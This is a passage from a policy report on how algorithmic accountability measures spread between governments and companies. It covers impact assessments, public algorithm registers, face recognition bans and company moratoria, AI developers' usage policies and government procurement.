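The clearest American attempt to extend impact assessments from agencies to companies is the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Members of Congress introduced it in April 2019, a year after AI Now's proposal, and reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The original bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, to require assessments from companies that had more than $50 million in annual revenue or held data on more than a million people. Later versions would also have required companies to send summaries to the commission. Congress had not passed any version by late 2026.

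Colorado went further in May 2024, with a law covering AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Organisations using those systems would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and give it to the state's attorney general on request. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, which applies from January 2027, relies on notices, explanations and human review of unfavourable decisions, and does not require impact assessments.

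California is an exception to this pattern. Privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026 require many businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people. As in Europe, assessments became mandatory through privacy law, while an attempt to require them through a law about algorithms failed.

Seven years after its directive took effect, Canada still had no general law holding companies to the same requirements as government departments. The government tried to regulate companies' AI through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). A privacy bill introduced in June 2026 includes some duties for automated decisions but deliberately leaves out AI as such.

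Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. The organisation using a high-risk system has to describe who could be harmed, how staff will supervise the system and what people can do if something goes wrong, and then notify a regulator. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, but also to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

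A city council that screens job applicants with a high-risk system would need this assessment, but a supermarket using the same software would not. The supermarket would still have duties under other parts of the act, and under the GDPR if it met the conditions. Public bodies do not have to comply with Article 27 yet, because the EU delayed the act's high-risk duties in 2026.

The Government of the Netherlands (2024) tested its own human rights assessment in several public organisations and recommended checking how well it matched Article 27. It also called for closer cooperation between organisations, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm, to avoid repeating work. Finally, it recommended clearer guidance on how this assessment relates to the others an organisation may have to complete, which companies may also come to want.

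### Microsoft's voluntary assessment

Some companies adopted impact assessments even though no law specifically required them. Microsoft, for example, published its template in June 2022 along with the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for its product teams. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams assess all of Microsoft's AI systems under the standard and have the results reviewed.

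At Microsoft, a team lists the system's intended uses, the people it could affect and the harm it could do to them, then explains how the team will reduce that harm. The company's Office of Responsible AI further reviews certain uses, including those that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

Under both Microsoft's assessment and Canada's tool, which came three years earlier, staff consider harm before launch and riskier systems get more scrutiny. But any sensible assessment would do this, and Microsoft did not adopt the distinctive parts of the Canadian design, such as the point totals and the four levels. A shared origin is at least as likely as copying. Microsoft already had to carry out data protection assessments in Europe, and one of its researchers had helped write AI Now's proposal.

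The two systems differ most in who can see the results. Canadian departments publish their completed assessments, whereas Microsoft published a blank form. Outsiders can see what the company asks its staff but usually not how they answered, and cannot check whether the company stopped a product because of a worrying answer. Microsoft's managers can impose consequences on a product team, so the team is accountable to them, but the people affected by the product have no comparable role.

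On the day it released the template, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces, and it linked the decision to the new standard. Researchers had criticised the science behind such features for years, though, so it is hard to know how much the internal process contributed.

### What happens when companies assess themselves

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst predicted many of these difficulties in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argues that because only the company knows its system well enough to assess it, regulators have to leave it a good deal of discretion, which it will use in its own interest. Its lawyers may not want staff to record possible harms, because the record could become evidence in court. Its managers may prefer a narrow definition of harm that doesn't delay a launch. The company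 can then comply with the law on paper without reconsidering the product, much as the employers in Lauren Edelman's research decided for themselves what equal treatment required.

New York City's Local Law 144 tested what companies do with discretion. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law's requirement for an independent bias audit of certain software used in hiring and promotion. The audit is narrower than an impact assessment because it covers only differences by sex, race and ethnicity. If the software selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, but the employer has to post a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the software.

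In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked compliance by having 155 student investigators search for 391 employers' documents as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover software only if its output largely determines the decision, for example by outweighing every other factor, and each employer judges whether its own software does. An employer that posts nothing might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not apply because its recruiters have enough influence, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

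Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, but employers with worse results had reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Better enforcement would help, but inspectors would still have to determine how much weight each employer gives to its software.

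There is little comparable data on internal assessments, so most of the evidence comes from employees. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had established standard documents, tools and steps in the release process. They were much less successful at changing products, because they had no authority over the teams that built them. Their most effective arguments were that a change would satisfy regulators or improve quality, and concerns that fitted neither argument were easy to set aside.

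Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies that involved industry practitioners and were published from 2019 to August 2025. They read every study without using generative AI. In the early studies, fairness testing and documentation usually depended on a few motivated employees. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated staff, regular tests and compulsory checklists. At some companies, managers now consider the quality of documentation when they judge an employee's performance.

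More than 120 of the studies nevertheless reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that the people doing it lacked training or expertise, and more than 100 described the available guidance and tools as too general. Staff worried that assessments were becoming a formality, particularly when someone else set the schedule. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies finding the time and money.

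These findings are good evidence that companies have adopted new procedures, but weaker evidence about the results. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. About 80% included participants in the United States, while only nine included anyone in Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Selbst is one of the other four. Despite the Microsoft connection, the review is quite blunt about companies' failure to fund the work.

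Experiments could test whether the forms themselves make a difference. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, 38 students worked in teams to assess an imagined generative AI product, using Canada's form, Microsoft's or one designed for US federal agencies. Early signs suggested that the exercise changed how they saw the product's risks. But the students didn't have to meet a launch date or persuade a manager, the obstacles company staff complain about most.

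Selbst expected much of this but still thought governments should require impact assessments. He argued that they have two purposes. One is to make a company think about harm early enough to prevent it, which depends on the company's good faith and will often fail. The other is to record what companies tested, considered and chose, so that regulators can write better rules later. Even an incomplete or self-serving record can help with that. He also expected the practice to change the industry's culture over time, as staff came to see documentation as part of doing the job properly.

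Deng and colleagues offer some support for the hope about culture. Besides the new roles and routines, they found that companies often began preparing for regulation before it arrived, and that staff used the prospect of a new law to get funding for their work. A bill can therefore affect companies even if it never passes, although that influence may fade if legislators keep retreating as they did in Colorado.

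The argument that people can learn from these records depends on someone outside the company being able to read them. Canada publishes its assessments, and a data protection authority can demand to see a company's, but Microsoft's completed forms mostly stay inside the company. Local Law 144 was a poor check on employers, but it required them to post their audits publicly, so researchers could count how few did and trace part of the problem to employers' freedom to decide whether the law covered them.

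## Registers: a government practice that companies rarely took up

People can't challenge an algorithmic system or ask to see its impact assessment if they don't know it exists. Some governments have responded with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the systems that an organisation or sector uses. New York's council dropped a plan for such a list in 2017, but several European cities and national governments have since published their own. Companies have rarely published one unless a law required it.

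### What an entry contains

According to the Dutch health inspectorate's entry in the national Algorithm Register, each new care provider fills in a form, and a decision tree (a fixed series of rules) then helps the inspectorate decide which providers to look at first. The inspectorate classes the algorithm as "impactful", a label that the register's guide, *About algorithms*, uses for algorithms that, for example, have legal consequences for people or sort them into categories. The inspectorate also reports that the algorithm is in use and that it has done a data protection impact assessment. The register's standard form has further fields for the legal basis, the data, the supplier, the risks and the part that staff play in decisions.

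Some organisations write much less. One listed a high-risk AI system for choosing which catering businesses to inspect under the alcohol laws, and added only that more information would follow. The entry for a recruitment tool, also high-risk, describes its recommendations as "objective, explainable and legally compliant", which sounds like the supplier's marketing. The impact assessment field is empty in both entries.

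The register's designers had ordinary people in mind. In 2023 the Algoritmeregister team identified nine groups of users and listed citizens first. Two years later the junior interior minister told parliament, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that the register was increasingly useful to public bodies, regulators and researchers. That makes sense, because an entry describes only the system in general, while someone who has lost a benefit wants to know what happened in their own case. A journalist or regulator can still use the entry to decide what to investigate.

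### From two cities to national governments

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020, using software from the same Finnish company, Saidot. Amsterdam's early entries included automated parking checks and a system for ranking reports of illegal holiday lets, while Helsinki's were mostly chatbots. In a description reproduced in Technology Bloggers' *Responsible Algorithm Use*, Amsterdam invited comments from readers and admitted that its list was incomplete. In 2021 the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned that such registers could encourage "ethics theater" by making AI look ordinary, even though automated systems had already done harm in welfare.

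The practice clearly spread between cities. Nine of them, including Amsterdam and Helsinki, worked together through the Eurocities network to agree on a common format for register entries. The Netherlands launched a national register in 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal.

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template with a short summary for the public and a longer technical section, in November 2021. From February 2024, central government departments had to complete it for tools that deal directly with the public or have a significant influence on decisions about people. This requirement was government policy, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025.

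The US federal inventories probably originated separately. In December 2020, only three months after the two cities opened their registers, President Trump ordered agencies to list their uses of AI. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. Agencies can leave out classified and sensitive uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. A year later agencies reported more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as in 2023.

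### How much the Dutch register covers

On 5 June 2026 the Dutch register held 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). It had reached 1,000 in July 2025. These counts measure something different from the 5% coverage reported in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), so the figures are compatible.

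The 1,450 descriptions come from the whole of government, including municipalities, and many of the algorithms are not AI. One entry covers fixed rules for calculating a tax bill. The auditors asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they had used or tried. The organisations reported 433, of which 22 were in the register. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), shows that only 120 of the 433 were in use, 167 were experiments, the organisations had ended 141, and the status of five was unknown. Not all 433 had to be in the register. Even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the 120 in use.

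*Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by the campaign group Open State Foundation, gives an even lower figure. It counted 286 impactful algorithms in the register, less than 2% of the estimated 16,000 in use or in development across government. The estimate comes from multiplying 1,600 public organisations by an average of ten impactful algorithms each. That average is an informed guess by the developers of the Dutch human rights assessment, so the 2% is much less reliable than the auditors' figure.

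Newer data suggest that central government has improved. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared the register with an inventory that ministries had made to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The ministries had identified 370 algorithms. They and their agencies had 199 in the register in July 2025 and 232 in late November. Coverage in November was therefore at most 63%, since some of the 232 may not have been in the inventory.

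The total is also a poor guide to which algorithms the public can now find. Between June and December 2025, nearly 20% of new or updated entries covered secure email or software that removes names from documents, while 15% covered municipalities' core work in welfare and care. The authority did welcome some entries on much more sensitive systems, such as the child protection board's system for predicting whether young sex offenders will reoffend.

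Participation is uneven as well. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined the register but published nothing. Staff time is one reason. Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) explains that an organisation has to find all its algorithms, classify them, write the descriptions and check them, and that people with the right skills are scarce. The ministry's enterprise agency had identified 38 algorithms and published 13. Some bodies do more than they have to. The competition regulator had no high-risk or impactful algorithms but planned to publish 10 to 20 others to show that it used them responsibly.

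The Dutch government has repeatedly missed its targets. In February 2023 a junior minister promised information on all government algorithms by the end of that year, as Compact's *Beyond transparency* recounts. Ministries later moved the date to 2025. The government had announced a legal duty to register in 2022, but in a 2025 letter the interior ministry rejected one for the time being, preferring common standards that auditors could check. The data protection authority still wants the duty. The record so far supports its case, because voluntary registration left large gaps even though a scandal had brought down a government and parliament kept asking about progress.

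### The EU database

The AI Act will require companies that develop high-risk systems, or sell them under their own name, to register them in a public database before putting them on the market. The requirement covers stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Companies must register systems for policing, migration and border control in a section that the public cannot see, and systems for critical infrastructure at the national level.

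Organisations that merely use a high-risk system have to register only if they are public bodies or act on behalf of one. If a city council and a supermarket buy the same software to screen job applicants, the supplier must register the product and the council must register its use of it, but registration is optional for the supermarket. Someone the supermarket rejected could therefore find the software in the database without learning that the supermarket used it. The Dutch data protection authority complained in 2026 that the public could see little about which hiring systems were available and who used them. The database should help show which systems are available, but it will not identify most private employers that use them.

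This design draws at least as much on product safety law as on city registers. The EU already had a database where manufacturers register the medical devices they sell. The AI Act treats high-risk systems similarly, which explains why it puts the main duty on the supplier.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time for technical standards and other support. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules from 2 August 2028.

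The delay also exempts some older systems. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that private employers bought in 2026 might therefore stay out of the database indefinitely if no one substantially modifies it.

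A provider can decide that its AI system is not high-risk even though it works in a sensitive field, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents. The original AI Act required the provider to register that system anyway. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement to reduce paperwork, but legislators kept it and simplified the form, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Regulators can also ask for the provider's reasons for deciding that the system is not high-risk.

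The EU's data protection authorities had objected to the proposal in January 2026, arguing that it would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption without good reason. That was probably the strongest argument against it, because registration lets outsiders notice that a company has exempted itself. The Dutch auditors had already seen a similar temptation in government, where organisations could avoid the act's strict requirements by classifying their systems as low-risk.

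### China's filing system

China put the duty to register on companies from the start. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, cover systems that personalise feeds, rank search results or assign work to couriers, among others. A company must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That August the regulator published its first list, of 30 algorithms, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The government later extended filing to services that generate text, images and other content.

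A filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it, a self-assessment of its security and a description for the public. The public sees only the description. In Bovens's terms, the regulator is a forum with real power over the company because it can order changes and impose fines, while users have a much smaller role. The rules contain some protections for consumers and workers, but the test for who must file shows how much the government cares about controlling public opinion.

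China's system came after the European city registers, but little suggests that it was based on them. Chinese websites have had to file with the authorities since 2000, which is a much closer precedent. The newer system also largely leaves out the state's own algorithms, which are the ones Amsterdam and Helsinki set out to list.

### Why companies publish so little

No major company appears to publish a full list of the algorithms it uses on its customers, job applicants and staff. Trade secrecy does not explain much of this, because a company worried about secrecy could publish vague entries instead of no list at all. The Dutch health inspectorate described its decision tree in a few sentences without publishing the rules, and Chinese companies with valuable algorithms file public descriptions of them.

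Companies may also not know which algorithms they have. Compact found that many organisations, including private ones, struggled to keep an inventory of their algorithms. But large companies can keep one when a regulator insists. In 2011, nine years before the public registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki, American bank regulators told banks to keep an inventory of the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired. These inventories were for managers and regulators, and borrowers had no right to see them.

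Buyer demand better explains why companies document their products but rarely publish registers. Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" about its AI services, and Amazon's cloud business publishes similar "service cards". Both describe what a product can do and where it may fail, which business customers need to know before they use it. Job applicants do not buy the software that screens their applications, and they have little power to make employers disclose it.

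Companies' lack of a duty to the public also matters, but the Dutch experience suggests that accepting such a duty in principle is not enough to fill a register. China's filings show that legal requirements work better, at least for companies.

The closest thing to a voluntary company register may be the 22 explanations Meta published in June 2023 of the AI systems that select and rank content on Facebook and Instagram. These cover some of its most influential algorithms, but not, for example, any it might use to manage staff. Two months later, EU rules began to require the largest platforms to explain how their recommendation systems work, so Meta was probably preparing for regulation of its own industry. There is no clear sign that it took the idea from a government register.

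## Bans: from city rules on police face recognition to companies' own restrictions

An agency can keep using a system after listing it in a register and publishing an assessment of its risks, but not if the system is banned. The best-known bans concern face recognition, software that identifies someone by comparing a photo of their face with a database. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its agencies from using it, and a year later three large technology companies placed limits on selling it to police.

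### San Francisco's ordinance

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) made it unlawful for any city department to obtain, keep, access or use face recognition technology. Departments also could not use information obtained from the technology, so the police could not get around the ban by asking someone else to run a search. The law exempted federally regulated parts of the airport and port. The district attorney and sheriff could also exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they needed a particular technology. A department that received a face match by accident had to log it. Anyone could sue the city over a violation after giving it 30 days to fix the problem.

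The ban was one paragraph in a longer surveillance law. For other technologies, such as licence plate readers, departments had to publish an inventory of what they owned, write an impact report before acquiring more and get the board's approval. The supervisors treated face recognition differently because they had already concluded that its danger to civil rights substantially outweighed its benefits.

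San Francisco's Board of Supervisors first approved the ban by eight votes to one, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that face recognition would help police find suspects and missing people faster and more cheaply. But the city gave up little at the time, because its police were not using the technology, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco’s ban on face recognition is only the start*. The ban caused more trouble for ordinary office equipment, so in December 2019 the board's *Ordinance No. 286-19* let departments own devices with built-in face recognition, such as many phones, provided that nobody used the feature.

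Companies and private individuals could still use face recognition. The supervisors said they were worried about continuous monitoring by the government, and they enforced the law partly by controlling departments' budgets and purchases, which they could not do with private businesses. Private use was also harder to oppose. Many people already unlocked their phones with their faces, and Joseph Jerome, a privacy lawyer, told MIT Technology Review that people respond strongly to the phrase "government surveillance", whereas proposals to restrict companies lead to arguments about beneficial innovation.

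In Illinois, by contrast, a 2008 law requires companies to get consent before collecting face data but exempts government agencies. Whether governments or companies first faced rules on face recognition therefore depended on the place.

### How far the bans spread

About 18 cities had banned police use of face recognition by the end of 2020, five more municipalities did so in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. A later count by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, found bans in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont. The United States has roughly 19,000 municipal governments, so the share with bans was far below the third of potential adopters at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip.

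Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. Its council unanimously passed two ordinances, one covering city departments and the other private businesses. The second made Portland the first American jurisdiction to ban private use of face recognition in public places, as the law firm Hunton (2020) noted. From January 2021, shops, restaurants and hotels could not use it on their premises. City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* makes exceptions for complying with other laws, unlocking one's own devices and detecting faces automatically in social media apps. A person harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater.

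Portland's ordinance therefore gives shoppers a remedy against shops, which San Francisco's law does not. But it does not cover private homes or clubs, and few cities copied it. Tenants in New York had complained to the city's task force about face recognition in their building. Campaigners there were still pressing for new rules on businesses and homes in 2026, according to *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026).

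### What three companies promised in June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020, and protests against police violence spread across the country. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft then announced limits on face recognition within four days of each other.

IBM acted first, writing to members of Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software and opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Its promise was the broadest of the three because it applied to all customers, though ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cited a report that IBM would keep supporting existing ones. The term "general-purpose" also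 left room for custom work. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers, and said this was consistent with its promise.

On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition product. It made an exception for organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children, and in May 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the moratorium in Amazon's terms of service was narrower than the one it had announced. From 26 June 2020, the terms applied it only to the comparison of faces in criminal investigations.

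This distinction mattered in January 2024, when journalists noticed Rekognition in the US Justice Department's public inventory of AI uses. The FBI planned to use it to find things such as nudity, weapons and explosives in images it had lawfully acquired. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, since Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, but did not answer directly when Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies. The case shows that a government register can help outsiders check a company's promise.

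On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Congress has not passed one. Microsoft later wrote the restriction into the terms of its cloud service, and in 2024 it also barred American police from doing face recognition with the OpenAI models it sells through that service.

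### Why the companies acted when they did

Companies had begun to limit face recognition before any city banned it, so the bans cannot have caused these early restrictions. Google said in December 2018 that its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. In April 2019, a month before San Francisco's vote, Smith said Microsoft had refused to sell the technology to a Californian law enforcement agency.

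The three companies' 2020 restrictions differed from the cities' rules. The cities restricted their own staff's use of face recognition, and San Francisco let residents sue. The companies restricted sales, but they could reverse those restrictions, and the public had no way to enforce them.

Cities and companies heard from the same campaigners. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) exposed Amazon's sales to police and led a coalition against them for two years before the moratorium, according to ACLU (2020). Its Northern California branch also belonged to the coalition behind San Francisco's ordinance. This documented contact suggests that the city bans and company restrictions had a common source more than it suggests that one led to the other.

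Other pressures had built up. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credited investors, civil society and researchers who had published the products' error rates by race and gender. In 2018, hundreds of Amazon employees had signed a letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. At the 2019 shareholders' meeting, a proposal to stop sales to governments won only about 2% of the vote, and Amazon continued those sales.

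These pressures help explain why the companies were thinking about face recognition in June 2020, but the protests best explain the timing. Amazon gave no reason for its decision. IBM's letter mentioned the deaths of Floyd and other Black Americans, and its recipients included sponsors of a police reform bill introduced the same day. The bill would have restricted federal officers' use of face recognition, including on body cameras, so the companies may have been preparing for regulation as well as responding to public anger. They were probably also watching each other, because once IBM had withdrawn, its rivals had to explain why they had not done the same.

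The protests affected cities and companies at the same time. Several city bans, including Portland's, came after Floyd's murder, so the increase in bans and the company moratoria partly share a cause. Earlier bans may have led executives to think national regulation was more likely. But without internal company records that mention those bans, the evidence better fits the explanation that the protests strengthened an existing campaign than that restrictions spread from cities to companies.

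### Other suppliers and weaker bans

Police still had access to face recognition after the large companies withdrew. Clearview AI, which built its database by collecting photos from the internet without asking the people in them, claimed more than 2,400 police customers by October 2020, according to Mother Jones (2020). In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under the Illinois law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. Police outside Illinois could still buy access, so a privacy law written for companies left Clearview more dependent on police customers.

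Police in cities with bans also asked other forces to run searches for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that San Francisco police had outsourced at least five searches, none of them successful. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to a neighbouring force, some of which led to arrests. An officer in that force ran searches on Clearview and emailed the results back. Clearview's ban on sharing accounts did little to stop police from sharing results.

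San Francisco's police later admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers. Secure Justice, a campaign group, sued the city, arguing that the problem was more widespread (Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*). The case was still ongoing in July 2026. The ban gave outsiders a rule they could ask a court to enforce, though it did not stop every search.

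Some governments dropped their bans. Virginia ended its ban on local police use of face recognition in July 2022, a year after approving it, and New Orleans overturned its ban the same month. California let a temporary ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the end of that year. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed this to rising crime and lobbying by the technology's developers.

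Virginia replaced its ban with conditions. Police may use only software whose accuracy the US government has evaluated, may not use it for live surveillance, and cannot get a warrant based on a match alone. Lashrecse Aird, the former legislator who led the campaign for the original ban, said that companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans elsewhere (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022)). If she was right, the industry was trying to spread a rival norm, under which police could use face recognition once it passed a test.

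San Francisco voters weakened the city's surveillance law in March 2024. Until then, police needed the Board of Supervisors' approval to use a new surveillance technology. Under San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), they can use it for a year before submitting a policy, and may then continue unless the board votes to reject the policy. In October 2024, police began testing GPS tags that officers fire at vehicles, and San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 50-26* (2026) approved them 18 months later.

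Proposition E did not repeal the face recognition ban, which was still in the San Francisco Administrative Code in late 2025. But the proposition exempted police cameras and drones from the chapter that contains the ban. A court might decide that the ban still covers them, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of that chapter.

In 2026 San Francisco's supervisors also considered auditing surveillance every five years instead of annually, according to San Francisco Public Press, and a separate bill would have made it more expensive to sue the city. *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), a critical account by the local news site 48 Hills, concluded that the ban had become ineffective.

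The movement has not all been in one direction. Milwaukee's police department has stopped using face recognition, but court cases involving its past searches continue (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice*).

### The EU's prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. As adopted in 2024, it listed eight:

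- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability to similar effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
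- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement

Most of these bans apply to both companies and public bodies. Neither a supermarket nor a city council may use AI to read its employees' emotions. Article 5's ban on live identification, however, applies only to law enforcement. It would not stop a supermarket from scanning shoppers' faces to spot known shoplifters, though the supermarket would have to satisfy the GDPR's strict rules on biometric data.

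If national law allows exceptions, police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. The act does not ban searching recorded footage afterwards, but it sets conditions for it.

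The EU's prohibitions took effect in February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The European Commission considered a temporary ban on face recognition in public places after San Francisco passed its ordinance, according to a leaked draft from January 2020, but there is little sign that it copied the city. San Francisco banned nearly all use by its departments, live or not, and made no general exception for serious crime.

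### Frontier developers' usage policies

Frontier developers set similar limits through usage policies, the rules that customers accept when they use a model. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ considerably on surveillance:

| Policy | Main restrictions | Exceptions | Changes since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Face recognition databases without consent; live biometric identification in public for law enforcement; predicting crime solely from profiling | Inferring emotions at work or school for medical or safety reasons | The January 2024 version told developers not to use biometric systems to identify people at all |
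| Anthropic, June 2024 | Tracking people without consent, including by face recognition; predictive policing; inferring traits such as race or union membership from biometric data | Police may use Claude for office work and to find missing people; some government agencies can negotiate different terms | A September 2025 revision reworded the police rules, which Anthropic said did not change what they allowed |
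| Google, December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people without consent; using biometric data without legally required consent | Educational, scientific or artistic uses, or substantial public benefit | In February 2025 Google dropped a separate 2018 pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms |

Two of these policies offer strong evidence that bans spread from law to companies. OpenAI's list closely follows Article 5 of the EU AI Act, down to the word "solely" in the rule about predicting crime and the medical and safety exception for inferring emotions. Anthropic's list of traits includes trade union membership, which is common in European data protection law but which an American company would be unlikely to think of on its own. Both companies had to consider the act because they have European customers, but they also applied its wording to customers elsewhere.

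The act's limits came with its wording. OpenAI's 2024 rule for developers plainly forbade a police force from using a model to compare a suspect's photo with its own collection of mugshots. The 2025 version forbids live identification and databases built without consent, and restricts some other uses of biometric data, but is less clear about such a search. A company can therefore end up forbidding less when it replaces its own broad rule with a more detailed legal one.

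Google's policy does not name face recognition. Its rule on biometric data depends on what consent the law requires, so it adds little where the law requires none. The rule against tracking people still applies in those cases.

These restrictions also matter less for face matching than for other kinds of surveillance. Police can buy specialised matching software from companies such as Clearview, whereas a general-purpose model is more useful for reading thousands of messages or combining records about one person. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for this kind of work in mass domestic surveillance.

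Each developer enforces its own policy, mainly by training models to refuse some requests, monitoring use and closing accounts. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently run from China, that had used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests. Outsiders could not check how many similar accounts it had missed. A person tracked with the help of one of these models can complain to the developer, but the policy does not give them a right to sue like the one shoppers have in Portland.

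## Procurement: how a government buyer passes norms to suppliers, and removes them

A developer writes its own usage policy, but a large customer can ask for different terms, and the US government is one of the largest. The government can use procurement, meaning its purchasing and the conditions it writes into contracts, to hold suppliers to rules that no law imposes on them. It can also press suppliers to give up rules of their own, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

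### How a condition reaches a developer

Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a large developer's AI model. If the White House wants agencies to see how such models performed in tests, its request has to pass through four steps:

1. A rule tells the agency to obtain test results.
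2. The agency writes this into its contract with the company.
3. The company passes the requirement on to the developer.
4. The developer supplies the results, and may then publish them or change its product for everyone.

The first step requires someone with authority over the agency. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, has that authority over most federal agencies. But a new administration can replace OMB's memoranda, which often exempt national security systems.

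At the second step, the agency needs staff who know what to ask for and another supplier it can use if the first one refuses. The Houston school district, for instance, signed a contract that gave it no right to see how its teachers' scores were calculated.

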